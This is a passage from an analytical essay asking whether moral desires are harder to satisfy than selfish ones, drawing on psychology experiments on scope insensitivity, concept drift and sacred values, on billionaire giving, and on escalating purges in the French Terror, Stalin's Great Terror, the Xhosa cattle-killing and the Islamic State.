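There is some evidence that selfish desires level off. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, an undated talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes a choice between a guaranteed happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (1 followed by 100 zeros). Most people apparently choose the ordinary life, though Salamon would not. Anyone who makes this choice by expected value, and expects nothing if the gamble fails, must value the googol years at less than ten times the ordinary life, which is a very low ceiling.

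But people often make the same kind of choice when other people's lives are at stake. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Someone who values lives linearly has no reason to prefer either, yet 72% chose the certain 200. When they described the same programmes to other students in terms of deaths, 78% took the gamble. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the same reversal, though a smaller one. So the students did not have a steady desire to save as many lives as possible, which the claim about moral desires seems to need.

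### Selfish desires without a ceiling

The best evidence that selfish desires have diminishing returns comes from happiness surveys. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Richard Layard and colleagues (2008) compared incomes with reported happiness in surveys covering more than 50 countries. They estimated that when someone's income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to about 42% of what it was. With logarithmic returns, it would fall slightly less, to 50%.

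People can get less satisfaction from each additional gain and still always want more. *Scarcity* (Claassen, 2009) describes how the British economist Lionel Robbins, and most economists after him, treated human wants as endless and the means of satisfying them as limited. Robbins did not divide wants into selfish and moral ones. Limited time and money restrict how far people can satisfy a wish for religious inspiration, just as they do with a wish for bread.

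Some selfish desires, such as the desire for rank, may hardly diminish as they are satisfied. In *Is More Always Better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between a world where they earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000, and one where they earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer in absolute terms but richer than their neighbours. Extra money satisfies a desire of this kind only until the neighbours get more too.

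The selfish desire to own things can also be hard to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people who want galaxies as collector's items, or who want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The second desire combines ownership with rank, and two rivals who both had it could use up any number of galaxies.

Selfish standards also rise with success. The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag asked people what income they would call good or sufficient, and found that a 10% rise in their own income raised the amount they named by around 6%. The higher standard therefore offsets most of the gain, but people still get somewhat closer to having enough.

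Many moral desires are easy to satisfy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes hypothetical deep ecologists who care more about the diversity of species than the number of animals. They might accept far fewer termites, and some might even be happy with lifelike robots. Althaus and colleagues note that even a sacred commitment to human rights is fairly easy to satisfy, because people can largely honour it by not killing or torturing anyone. That commitment doesn't require more of a government as it gets richer.

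How hard a desire is to satisfy therefore seems to depend less on whether it is selfish or moral than on its form. Desires to have the most, or to have as many as possible of something, are hard to satisfy in either case. The claim that people's moral desires are hard to satisfy is about how many people have moral desires for as many of something as possible.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

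People who wanted to save as many lives as possible should pay noticeably more to save more of them. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* by asking shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating waterfowl from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

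A hundredfold increase in birds, from the smallest number to the largest, raised the payment by 10%. If that pattern continued, doubling the payment would take about 350 trillion times as many birds.

People say they would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. A limited budget can't explain it. Someone who earns $40,000 a year, values income logarithmically, cares equally about every bird and would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should be willing to pay about $7,300 to save 200,000. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggested that people picture a single exhausted, oil-soaked bird, and that their answer expresses how they feel about that picture.

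David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Each participant judged both diseases, and nearly two-thirds wanted more lives saved for the same money when the disease was deadlier, apparently because they were judging the share of deaths the institute prevented. A desire to solve most of a problem has a stopping point, unlike a desire to save as many people as possible.

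The bird study's questionnaire described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so someone who thought in percentages had some reason to give nearly the same answer for each. Economists who defend such surveys, including Richard Carson, have also criticized the study for interviewing people in shopping malls. Better surveys often find that people will pay more for a larger benefit, though usually much less than proportionally.

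It is also possible that people care about the numbers but can't feel the difference between them. Few would say on reflection that the other 198,000 birds were worth only $8. The experiments are good evidence of what moral desires make people do, but weaker evidence of what people would want if they thought it through. What people do is probably the better predictor of whether they will take extreme action.

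### What billionaires do with the money

Billionaires are a natural test, because another house or car can't add much to their comfort. If their moral desires were linear, so that each additional amount of good mattered to them as much as the last, even weak moral desires should account for most of their spending by now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of their investment income. They assume a 5% real return on billionaires' total wealth of about $16 trillion, which comes to $800 billion a year. Figures for billionaires' total giving are harder to find, but people with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires give at the same rate as the rest of the group, they give $40–50 billion a year.

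The income in this calculation is notional because it includes gains on shares that billionaires haven't necessarily sold. Giving makes up a larger share of their spending, which MacAskill and Moorhouse guess is 20–50%. That would put billionaires' total spending at $100–250 billion a year. The remaining $550–700 billion of income goes back into investments, so it isn't spent on comfort or charity.

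The purpose of that money makes a large difference. Some billionaires may want to keep control of a company or stay ahead of other billionaires, which are selfish desires that returns on capital will not satisfy. Others may plan to give the money away later. A donor who leaves everything to a foundation will seem ungenerous in the annual figures until the year they die.

The share of their money that people give has very little correlation with how rich they are, and the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. Real donors therefore look less like the linear altruist and more like the altruist whose moral goal took the same share of every budget. This evidence is imperfect, because the people who care most about giving may give their money away before they get rich, or never go into business at all. But it suggests that most rich people's moral desires weaken about as fast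 as their selfish ones as they spend more on each.

### Seeing more of what there is less of

A moral desire might still be insatiable because the standard keeps moving. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues studied a simple version of this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), which reports seven laboratory experiments, typically with a few dozen people in each. In the basic one, people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the experiment. By the end, they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

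As blue dots became rarer, people widened their concept of blue, even when researchers warned them about the change, or asked them to be consistent and offered them money for it. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the concept shrank. People also widened their concepts when they judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening and whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began rejecting ones they would have accepted earlier.

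This could happen because people judge each case partly by its rank among recent cases. Suppose an inspector always condemns the worst tenth of a city's factories. Even if every factory halves its accidents, the inspector still condemns a tenth. Levari (2022) later argued, in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, that a long-known tendency of this kind explains the results. Real judgements depend much less on rank than the inspector's do. In the dot experiment, for example, people kept calling the most purple dots purple.

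Wanyi Lyu and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*. As blue dots became rare, participants became more willing to call a doubtful dot blue, but less willing when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Moral judgements mostly come without such feedback. Nobody could show an inquisitor the true number of heretics in a town, so he is in the same position as the participants whose concept of blue widened.

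These experiments are good evidence that standards can drift without anybody deciding to raise them, but poor evidence that moral desires in particular are insatiable, because the same drift happens with dots, which nobody has strong feelings about. The experiments also didn't test whether people keep working just as hard against the milder cases. Someone who now finds a rude remark threatening may not be willing to give up an evening to prevent it. And a wider concept is sometimes a better one. People who had stopped the worst beatings of children were right to start counting neglect as cruelty too. The experiments also leave out a motive to keep raising the standard that arises when members of a movement compete to appear purest.

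### Offers that make things worse

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied people whose moral demands were already firm. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read one of three hypothetical peace deals, chosen at random. The basic deal required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. The other two deals kept those terms. One added a material benefit, and in the other, the opposing side also gave up something it held sacred.

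Nearly half of the settlers and about four in five of the refugees said that the concession could never be permissible, whatever the benefit. Among people who took this view, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while a painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. People who didn't hold the value sacred disliked the deal less when it came with a material benefit.

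A later study of Iranians by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010), including Ginges and Atran, found a similar backlash among the minority who treated their country's nuclear programme as sacred. The random assignment makes it likely that the offers caused the reaction. But the deals were hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by telling a researcher that an offer was an outrage. The two studies also share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

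Like the family that won't sell its burial plot, the settlers were hard to persuade with money, but they wanted only a limited amount of land. A settler who would refuse any sum for a hill did not want more hills when offered more money.

### Minding what other people think

Moral desires may also be harder to satisfy because they extend to what other people do. Someone who loves coffee doesn't usually mind if the neighbours drink tea, but someone who thinks abortion is murder can't be content with never having one. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis looked for this difference by comparing people who felt equally strongly about an issue but differed in how far they saw it as a matter of right and wrong.

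The participants in the four studies were ordinary adults and students. In the first two, people who saw an issue in more moral terms were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used. In the third, they sat farther from a person they believed disagreed with them. In the fourth, small groups had to work out a procedure for settling a contested issue. Groups divided over a morally charged issue were less friendly and less cooperative, and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure.

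These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how extreme, important and certain people's attitudes were, so moral conviction seems to be more than a strong opinion. Jennifer Wright and colleagues (2008) found similar intolerance in separate experiments, and Skitka and colleagues (2013) found it in China as well as the United States. But researchers can't randomly assign moral convictions, so some other trait could cause both the conviction and the intolerance.

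Sitting a little farther away from someone is also much milder than persecuting them. The studies do support the idea that moral desires tend to include demands on other people, which leaves far more to be dissatisfied about. A desire about one person's behaviour covers billions more people if it extends to everyone's. It still isn't endless, because the number of people is finite, and most people in the studies wanted only to keep their distance.

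### One need that crowds out the rest

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist who has studied terrorists for many years, explains extremism differently. In *On the Psychology of Extremism* (2021), he and his colleagues argue that people normally behave moderately because they have several needs that limit one another. A hungry person wants to eat, but they also want to stay healthy and keep their friends, so they don't eat just anything or steal food. When one need becomes dominant, the others weaken, and actions that they used to rule out become acceptable.

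A purely selfish need can crowd out others. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, 36 conscientious objectors volunteered to live on about half their normal food for six months. They lost around a quarter of their weight, became obsessed with food and recipes, and lost interest in sex and in each other. Drug addiction follows a similar pattern. On Kruglanski's account, an addict and a suicide bomber differ in which need has crowded out the others.

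*Forgetting All Else*, by James Shah, Ron Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), tested part of the mechanism. In several experiments, students named their goals and then did quick word-recognition tasks. When a prompt reminded them of a goal they were committed to, they were slower to recognise words related to their other goals. The effect was stronger in people who were more committed. But it was a delay of a fraction of a second in a laboratory, which is far from enough to explain why someone would devote their life to an armed movement.

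Kruglanski thinks the dominant need among violent extremists is usually significance, the wish to matter and be respected. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) examined this in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, using records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered economic or social failures were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends. The study compared violent offenders with nonviolent ones, so it doesn't show why most people who fail at work or in love never join a movement. Kruglanski and other collaborators also linked feelings of humiliation to more extreme views in studies of detained militants in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Much of this evidence comes from Kruglanski and people who work with him.

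If the theory is right, some apparently moral desires are hard to satisfy because a selfish desire lies behind them. A man who joins a holy war to feel important may not be satisfied when the war is won, since he would lose that importance in peacetime. The theory would also explain why some people move easily between opposed causes, like the American neo-Nazi who converted to Islam and killed his roommates. But it fits Zell Kravinsky less well, and it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who gives up a great deal for a cause secretly wants respect.

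On this account, even an ordinary, limited goal can lead to extreme action once a person's other needs have stopped competing with it.

### Most people, a few, or people after reflection

Probably only a small minority of people have insatiable moral desires today. The typical person in these studies would pay about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, and the typical rich person gives no larger a share than a poorer one. Forethought also considers desires that keep growing on a cosmic scale very rare today, though more likely among altruistic people. Althaus and colleagues think there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 radical negative utilitarians on Earth. They estimate that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views, but many of those people may want something limited, such as a religious law for their own country.

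Reflection might make such desires more common. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Lucius Caviola, Althaus and two colleagues studied how people judge populations of different sizes (*Population Ethical Intuitions*, 2022). People cared about both the total welfare in a population and the average. They cared enough about the average that they sometimes preferred to add suffering people to an even more miserable world, because this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, participants gave more weight to the total. This is a step toward linear value, since a total can always be larger, but someone can judge that a larger happy population is better without being willing to give everything they have to create one.

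People may also decline to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person might suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people often see the person they would become after so much reflection as an unappealing alien.

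The insatiable desires that emerge need not be altruistic. Forethought expects that great wealth, and advice from very capable AI, would lead many more kinds of people to want things in proportion to their resources. Its rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, only about one in 100 of the people with such desires will be. The other 99 would want more of something else, such as galaxies to own or worshippers for their god.

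A small group could still become important by being patient. Someone who cares as much about people in 500 years as about people today has a reason to save instead of spending. Suppose such savers hold 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of the world's wealth after about 470 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will favour good values in particular, because a patient egoist or a patient zealot would save just as much. The savers' heirs would also have to keep the founders' goals for centuries, which few families or churches have done.

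## What happened when movements pursued goals they could not reach?

Movements with vast goals have seldom been willing to wait centuries to reach them. The Jacobins in France, Stalin's secret police, the Xhosa of southern Africa and the Islamic State all tried to reach theirs within a few years. All four failed, and for a time each responded by demanding more. Each case also has a rival explanation that doesn't involve an insatiable goal, such as war, fear, career incentives or colonial pressure. Because all four are famous disasters, they are better evidence of how escalation works than of how often it happens.

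### The French Terror

The Jacobins, the radical party that dominated France in 1793 and 1794, wanted a republic, but they also hoped to build a better world, as the historian Linton (2018) writes in *The French Revolution's Angel of Death*. They thought this world needed citizens who put the public good before themselves, a quality they called virtue. Virtue is hard to observe, since an ambitious fraud and a sincere patriot can make the same speech. In *De la vertu en politique*, a review of Linton's book on the Terror, Jourdan (2014) writes that a true patriot therefore had to be ready to sacrifice his own life and the lives of those close to him, and that in the end only death could prove his virtue.

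The Convention, France's governing assembly, set up a Revolutionary Tribunal in March 1793, when the country was at war with much of Europe and a revolt was starting in the Vendée, in the west. In September the Convention ordered the arrest of suspects, including former nobles who had not constantly shown their attachment to the Revolution. In October the tribunal condemned the leaders of the Girondins, a more moderate group of republicans. The following March it condemned Jacques Hébert and his allies, who wanted the Terror to go further. In April it condemned Georges Danton and Camille Desmoulins, who wanted to relax the Terror. Desmoulins had been at school with Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known Jacobin.

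Robespierre and his allies then proposed the Law of 22 Prairial, which the Convention passed on 10 June 1794. It made death the only penalty for anyone the tribunal convicted. Its long list of enemies of the people, reproduced in *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)* by the university history centre CHNM, includes traitors and dishonest army contractors, but also anyone who spreads false news, causes discouragement, depraves morals or weakens "the energy and the purity of revolutionary and republican principles". Jurors could convict on "moral" proof, without witnesses. The law granted defence counsel to slandered patriots but not to conspirators, even though the trial was supposed to determine which the accused was.

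Over the next seven weeks the tribunal sentenced about 1,400 people to death, according to the *Telos* article *The Law of 22 Prairial*. CHNM places two-thirds of all the tribunal's executions in this period, though other counts put the share at only a little over half. Most victims of the Terror died elsewhere in France. World History Encyclopedia's *Reign of Terror* estimates 30,000 to 50,000 deaths in ten months.

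On 26 July 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that conspirators remained among its members, but refused to name them. Any deputy could now suspect that Robespierre meant him. The next day the deputies shouted Robespierre down and ordered his arrest, and on 28 July he went to the guillotine with 21 others. The Convention repealed the Law of 22 Prairial four days later.

War and fear explain much of this. Macmillan's *The Law of 22 Prairial (1794)* places the law in the context of the war with Austria and Prussia, and the Jacobins had good reason to expect death if they lost. But CHNM points out that the worst dangers had eased by June 1794, including the threat of invasion, the civil war in the Vendée and the grain shortage in Paris. If danger alone had driven the Terror, the killing should have slowed.

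One answer is that nobody in Paris could be sure the danger had passed. In late May a man had shot at one of Robespierre's colleagues, and the decisive victory at Fleurus didn't come until 16 days after the law. But the executions went on for a month after Fleurus. In *The Law of Prairial and the Great Terror* (translated 2012), the French socialist leader Jean Jaurès argues that Robespierre also sped up the Terror because he wanted to finish it, since the prisons were too full and he felt unable to open them. But the law counted discouraging people as a crime, so there was no hope of finding the last enemy.

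Historians now tend to look for an explanation between blaming circumstances and seeing terror as inherent in the Revolution. Timothy Tackett's attempt, discussed in the New York Review of Books, focuses on the revolutionaries' emotions. Fear probably explains why the Terror began. The belief in virtue helps explain why it continued after the danger eased, but it lasted only a couple of months more, and the surviving deputies quickly gave it up once Robespierre was dead.

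### Stalin's quotas

*Actualité de la Terreur* (2023) quotes Michel Biard and Linton, who insist that Robespierre was not Stalin. The scale of Stalin's killings alone supports their point. His police executed more than 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, according to Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). Archives have since shown that the great majority of the victims were not party members and that the police arrested them to fill regional quotas, as The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938* explains. The show trials of leading Communists had led many people to think the Terror was a purge within the party.

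The largest operation grew out of a worry about peasants. In the early 1930s the state had deported families it classed as kulaks, or prosperous peasants, and by 1937 many had served their terms and gone home. According to the Hoover Institution, on 2 July that year Stalin submitted a Politburo decision that blamed returning kulaks and criminals for most anti-Soviet crime. It ordered regional officials to register all of them and have the most hostile shot. Gregory recounts in *Lenin's Brain* that Nikolai Yezhov, head of the NKVD secret police, met Stalin fifteen times over the next four weeks.

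Yezhov signed Order 00447 on 30 July. *Mass Repressions* (Ezhov, 1937) shows that by then the targets had expanded to include church activists and former members of opposition groups. The order divided them into people to shoot and people to imprison, and gave each region a quota for both. Panels of three officials, called troikas, would pass the sentences. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* gives the totals as 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp sentences over four months. As written, the order set a satiable goal, with a fixed number and a deadline.

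Regional officials kept asking for larger quotas of executions and camp sentences. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo told most regions to finish within their quotas by 15 February, but more requests arrived, as Bukovsky Archive's *31 January 1938, Pb 5748* (2017) notes. On the night of 4 February, after six months of killing, officials in the Gorky region, east of Moscow, telegraphed Stalin that their troika had completed its work and sentenced 9,600 people. In the telegram, reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region (4 Feb ’38*, No 95/III)* (2016), they added that the region's registers listed up to 9,000 anti-Soviet kulaks, almost as many people as they had already sentenced, and asked for another 3,000 executions and 2,000 camp sentences.

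The operation lasted almost sixteen months instead of the planned four. The troikas sentenced 767,000 people and had 387,000 of them shot, five times the original quota for executions. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) gives similar figures. The operation ended in November 1938, when the leadership abolished the troikas and Yezhov lost his post, and he was shot in 1940.

Career incentives could explain much of the growth, even if nobody was trying to create a society free of enemies. Officials who reported that no enemies were left in their region risked being suspected themselves, so they had reason to show vigilance by asking for higher quotas. The pressure didn't all come from Moscow. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD 0rder 00447* (2010) examines how the regions influenced the choice of targets, the size of the first quotas and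 the extension of the deadline.

Soviet factory directors usually bargained for lower production quotas, because missing a large one was dangerous. Regional officials asked for higher execution quotas, partly because confessions under torture made new victims easy to find, and partly because nobody expected Stalin to complain that a region had killed too many people. In a toast in November 1937, he promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the socialist state, even in thought. No official could prove that his region had no such enemies left, because nobody can count hostile thoughts.

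The goal therefore affected what the incentives rewarded. It is less clear how sincerely Stalin held it. He may mainly have had the limited aim of removing possible traitors before a war he expected, and he stopped the operation when it suited him. In the earlier model, a leader who gave the search for traitors absolute priority would have ordered the next purge.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa, who lived in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, destroyed mainly their own livelihood. In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse began to report messages from the dead, who promised to rise and bring healthy new cattle once the people had killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn, stopped planting and given up witchcraft. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, believed her and backed these demands. Peires (1987) argues in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that believers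 expected the whole earth to be renewed in a repeat of the Creation.

Nongqawuse first said the dead would rise in mid-August 1856. They did not rise then, or in November, or the following January or February. Peires (1986) explains in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that the movement survived because Nongqawuse and her uncle Mhlakaza blamed these failures on the people who had kept their cattle. They said the new herds could not appear until all the old cattle were dead. After each failure the believers pressed the unbelievers harder, trying to kill their cattle and destroy their gardens, until the country was close to civil war. The movement collapsed after another disappointment in May 1857.

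A prophecy that requires everyone to obey almost always has an excuse for failing. Suppose there are 10,000 homesteads and each independently has a 99.9% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. In Nongqawuse's case, something like 15% of men refused, so the condition was clearly not met. Peires points out that the unbelievers' refusal delayed the discovery that the prophecy was false.

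Obedience also became a test of character. Chief Mhala believed that a man proved he was free of witchcraft by killing his cattle. Believers called themselves "the soft ones", meaning people who gave way to the common good, and used a word meaning "hard" or "stingy" for those who refused. When one young woman told her father she could see only thorn bushes on a hillside where he saw signs of the new world, he threatened to kill her if she said it again. Futshane, an elderly councillor, refused to kill his cattle for over a year, then began slaughtering them so furiously that his son fled with his own herd.

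About 85% of Xhosa men killed their cattle, some 400,000 animals in all. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least as many left home in search of food. The Cape government gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and to its African allies.

Killing a herd that may soon die anyway is not so strange, but Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind Great Cattle Killing* (2026) recalls that colonial writers long treated the episode as proof that Africans were irrational. The Xhosa had just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and took their cattle. A new governor, Sir George Grey, was putting magistrates over their chiefs. Then lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease brought by ship from Europe, killed as many as 100,000 of their animals. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 out of 2,500.

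Peires shows that the disease was necessary for the movement. Chief Anta's cattle never caught it, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part. Chief Feni opposed the killing until April 1857, when his own cattle fell ill, and then joined in although the prophecy had already failed several times. But disease alone wasn't enough. The Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. Hostility to the British doesn't explain who believed either. Mjuza, who had led an attack on a mission and been shot in the stomach by the British, visited Nongqawuse and decided she was a fake.

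So many Xhosa wanted the prophecy to be true because of the pressures they were under. It outlasted four failures, each of which left them with less food, because it demanded complete obedience. The main record of the original vision deserves some caution, because W. W. Gqoba, a Xhosa Christian who had lived through the events, published it in 1888 as part of an argument. Bradford and Qotole's *A great debate* describes it as an attack on the colonial claim that the chiefs had been plotting war. But colonial officials' letters from the time confirm the dates and that unbelievers were blamed.

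Most of the believers don't fit the description of fanatics. Many were desperate, some killed their cattle under threats from relatives, and one of Sarhili's councillors killed his purely out of loyalty and then lost his mind. A movement can apparently follow an impossible demand to the end even when few of its members are fanatical.

### Unbelievers all the way down

The Islamic State, which declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014, wanted a community of Muslims with no trace of polytheism. It inherited a rule from Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab, who founded the strict Wahhabi movement in the eighteenth century: anyone who fails to condemn polytheists as unbelievers, or doubts that they are, is an unbeliever too. Under the Islamic State, takfir, the condemnation of someone as an unbeliever, could mean death.

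*Islamic State Divided* explains the difficulty. Anyone who does not condemn an unbeliever is also an unbeliever, as is anyone who does not condemn that person, and so on. The chain stops only when everyone left in the group is willing to condemn everyone already removed from it. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, one in ten hesitates at each step. The first step condemns 100 people, and the second condemns the 90 who hesitate to condemn those 100. Fewer than half the group remain after seven steps, and only 98 people remain after 22.

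Most jihadists avoided this by accepting ignorance as an excuse. A villager who prayed to a dead saint might not know it was polytheism, so a Muslim could hesitate to condemn him without becoming an unbeliever. Ahmad al-Hazimi, a Saudi preacher who does not seem to have been a jihadist, rejected the excuse. In *Ideological Infighting in the Islamic State*, Bunzel (2019) uses leaked documents to trace what happened when al-Hazimi's followers joined the group.

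By 2014 extremists within the Islamic State had decided that some of the group's leaders were unbelievers because they had not condemned Ayman al-Zawahiri, the head of al-Qaida. Hamming (2021) explains in *Al-Hazimiyya* that, by the same reasoning, the caliph, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was also an unbeliever if he did not condemn al-Zawahiri. A judge named Abu Umar al-Kuwaiti argued that the group should excommunicate al-Baghdadi, and the group executed al-Kuwaiti in September 2014. According to an internal report of November 2015, the group had killed about 70 of these extremists, while more than 50 had escaped to Turkey. Its leaders also forbade members to discuss the matter.

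The argument returned in a new form in February 2016, when a committee began to question the group's scholars. A new wave of extremists was supposedly the problem, but the committee concluded that they were mostly reacting to something worse, an excess of moderation. That May one of its leaders issued a compromise. MEMRI's *Dispute Over Takfir Rocks ISIS* describes the terms: members had to condemn polytheists, but could not also condemn Muslims who merely failed to do so, because the chain of condemnation would never end.

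Air strikes then killed the men who had held the compromise together. On 17 May 2017 the group's executive committee, which had new members, declared that condemning polytheists was a basic principle of the religion, and it counted people who vote in elections as polytheists. Turki al-Binali, a leading scholar, complained that most people now thought the Islamic State had excommunicated everyone outside its borders. An American air strike killed him at the end of the month, and his friends suspected that his rivals had given away his location. In September al-Baghdadi withdrew the statement and dissolved the committee. The faction behind the statement lost ground, then recovered some of it, and neither faction really won. The group lost its last territory in 2019, and Hamming thinks the conflict between the factions has eased slightly since.

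Some of this was an ordinary struggle for power. Hamming describes the factions competing for control of the executive committee, and Bunzel notes that the quarrel got worse as the group lost territory in 2016 and 2017. But the first executions came in the summer of 2014, when the group was still winning. Ambition also doesn't explain why people risked their lives over whether takfir was a foundation of the religion or only one of its requirements.

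Belief therefore explains more here than in the other three cases, although it accounts for far fewer deaths. The purges killed perhaps a few hundred members of a group that killed many thousands of outsiders. The group's own spokesman seems to have had little patience for the argument. In one account, he told a purist to look at the men dying at the front, saying he had no time to discuss such things with stupid people.

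### Why members outbid one another

In all these cases, members had reason to appear more committed than the people around them. Suppose ten officials each propose a number of arrests, and their leader investigates whoever proposes the fewest. If everyone proposes 100, an official who proposes 101 is safe, which gives the other nine a reason to propose 102. The proposals keep rising, and an outsider would take all ten officials for fanatics, even if they privately think 20 arrests would be plenty.

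Rival movements can do the same to each other. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), the Islamic State was good at outcompeting al-Qaida for recruits. It also describes "takfirism within takfirism" (takfirism is the practice of declaring other Muslims apostates). A group that recruits by being the strictest will draw the people most likely to decide that it isn't strict enough.

Zeal was often dangerous too, which the usual account of purity spirals leaves out. The French tribunal executed Hébert's radicals before it executed Danton's moderates. The Islamic State killed its strictest members, and Stalin had Yezhov shot. If the leader in the example also investigates whoever proposes the most arrests, officials will try to propose about as many as everyone else, and the number will stop rising. But it won't fall, because any official who proposes fewer arrests than the others will be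 investigated for proposing the fewest.

Leaders seem to punish zeal mainly when it threatens them. Al-Baghdadi acted against the purists once their logic applied to him too, and he later gave some of them senior posts to keep their supporters happy. The French deputies united against Robespierre when they thought they might be next. Stalin was never in danger from his own purge, which may be one reason it went on so long. A terror can therefore end when its class of enemies grows to include enough people with the power to stop it, which peasants on a register in Gorky did not have.

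Failure made outbidding worse because members could disagree about its cause. When a harvest fails or a city falls, members can blame the plan or blame traitors. Blaming the plan calls the goal into question, so in a movement that punishes doubt, it is much safer to defend the goal by blaming traitors. The class of enemies then grows without anyone deciding to widen it, much as people in the laboratory began to see purple dots as blue.

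### Movements that stopped

The Islamic State called its purists Kharijites, after a movement that began in 657. The original Kharijites broke with the caliph Ali because he had agreed to let people arbitrate a dispute that they thought only God could judge, and one of them later murdered him. Their strictest branch, the Azariqa, considered Muslims who did not join them unbelievers whom they could kill. Hamming notes that the Azariqa disappeared after they were suppressed in 699, while two other branches lasted a few centuries. Only the Ibadis survive, and they are now the main religious community in Oman.

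The Ibadis kept the ideal of a just community under a pious leader, but they allowed believers to live outside such a community. They classed other Muslims as ungrateful to God, a lesser fault than polytheism, and so could marry them, inherit from them and live among them. They also taught that believers too weak to set up a just state could practise their faith quietly under an unjust ruler, so failing to reach the goal did not prove treason. These teachings had practical reasons too, because the Ibadis began as a minority in the trading city of Basra and needed their neighbours.

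Part of the explanation is that sects that fight everyone tend to die out, so the survivors will look moderate even if no sect ever changes its mind, and the Ibadis were fairly moderate from early on. Al-Qaida also restrained its members' use of takfir, though it went on killing outsiders. Osama bin Laden forbade members to practise takfir, told recruits to leave it to scholars, and made those with extreme opinions take a corrective course. Hamming says the issue never got out of control in al-Qaida as it did in the Islamic State.

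The Chinese Communist Party is a better example of a movement that changed. During the Cultural Revolution it encouraged millions of young people to hunt for hidden enemies. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successors arrested the radicals closest to him. By the end of 1978 the party's leading figure was Deng Xiaoping. The party had purged him twice, and Red Guards had persecuted his son, who afterward lost the use of his legs. In 1981 the party formally condemned the Cultural Revolution.

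Several things probably made this possible. After Mao died, officials could no longer win his approval by being more radical than their rivals. The new leaders knew from experience what a purge was like. They also had officials compete over economic growth instead. Growth is an endless goal too, but officials can pursue it by letting farmers sell their crops, without hunting for traitors. The party stayed authoritarian and kept Mao's portrait on Tiananmen Square, so it ended the purges without giving up power or admitting that Mao had been mostly wrong.

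### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

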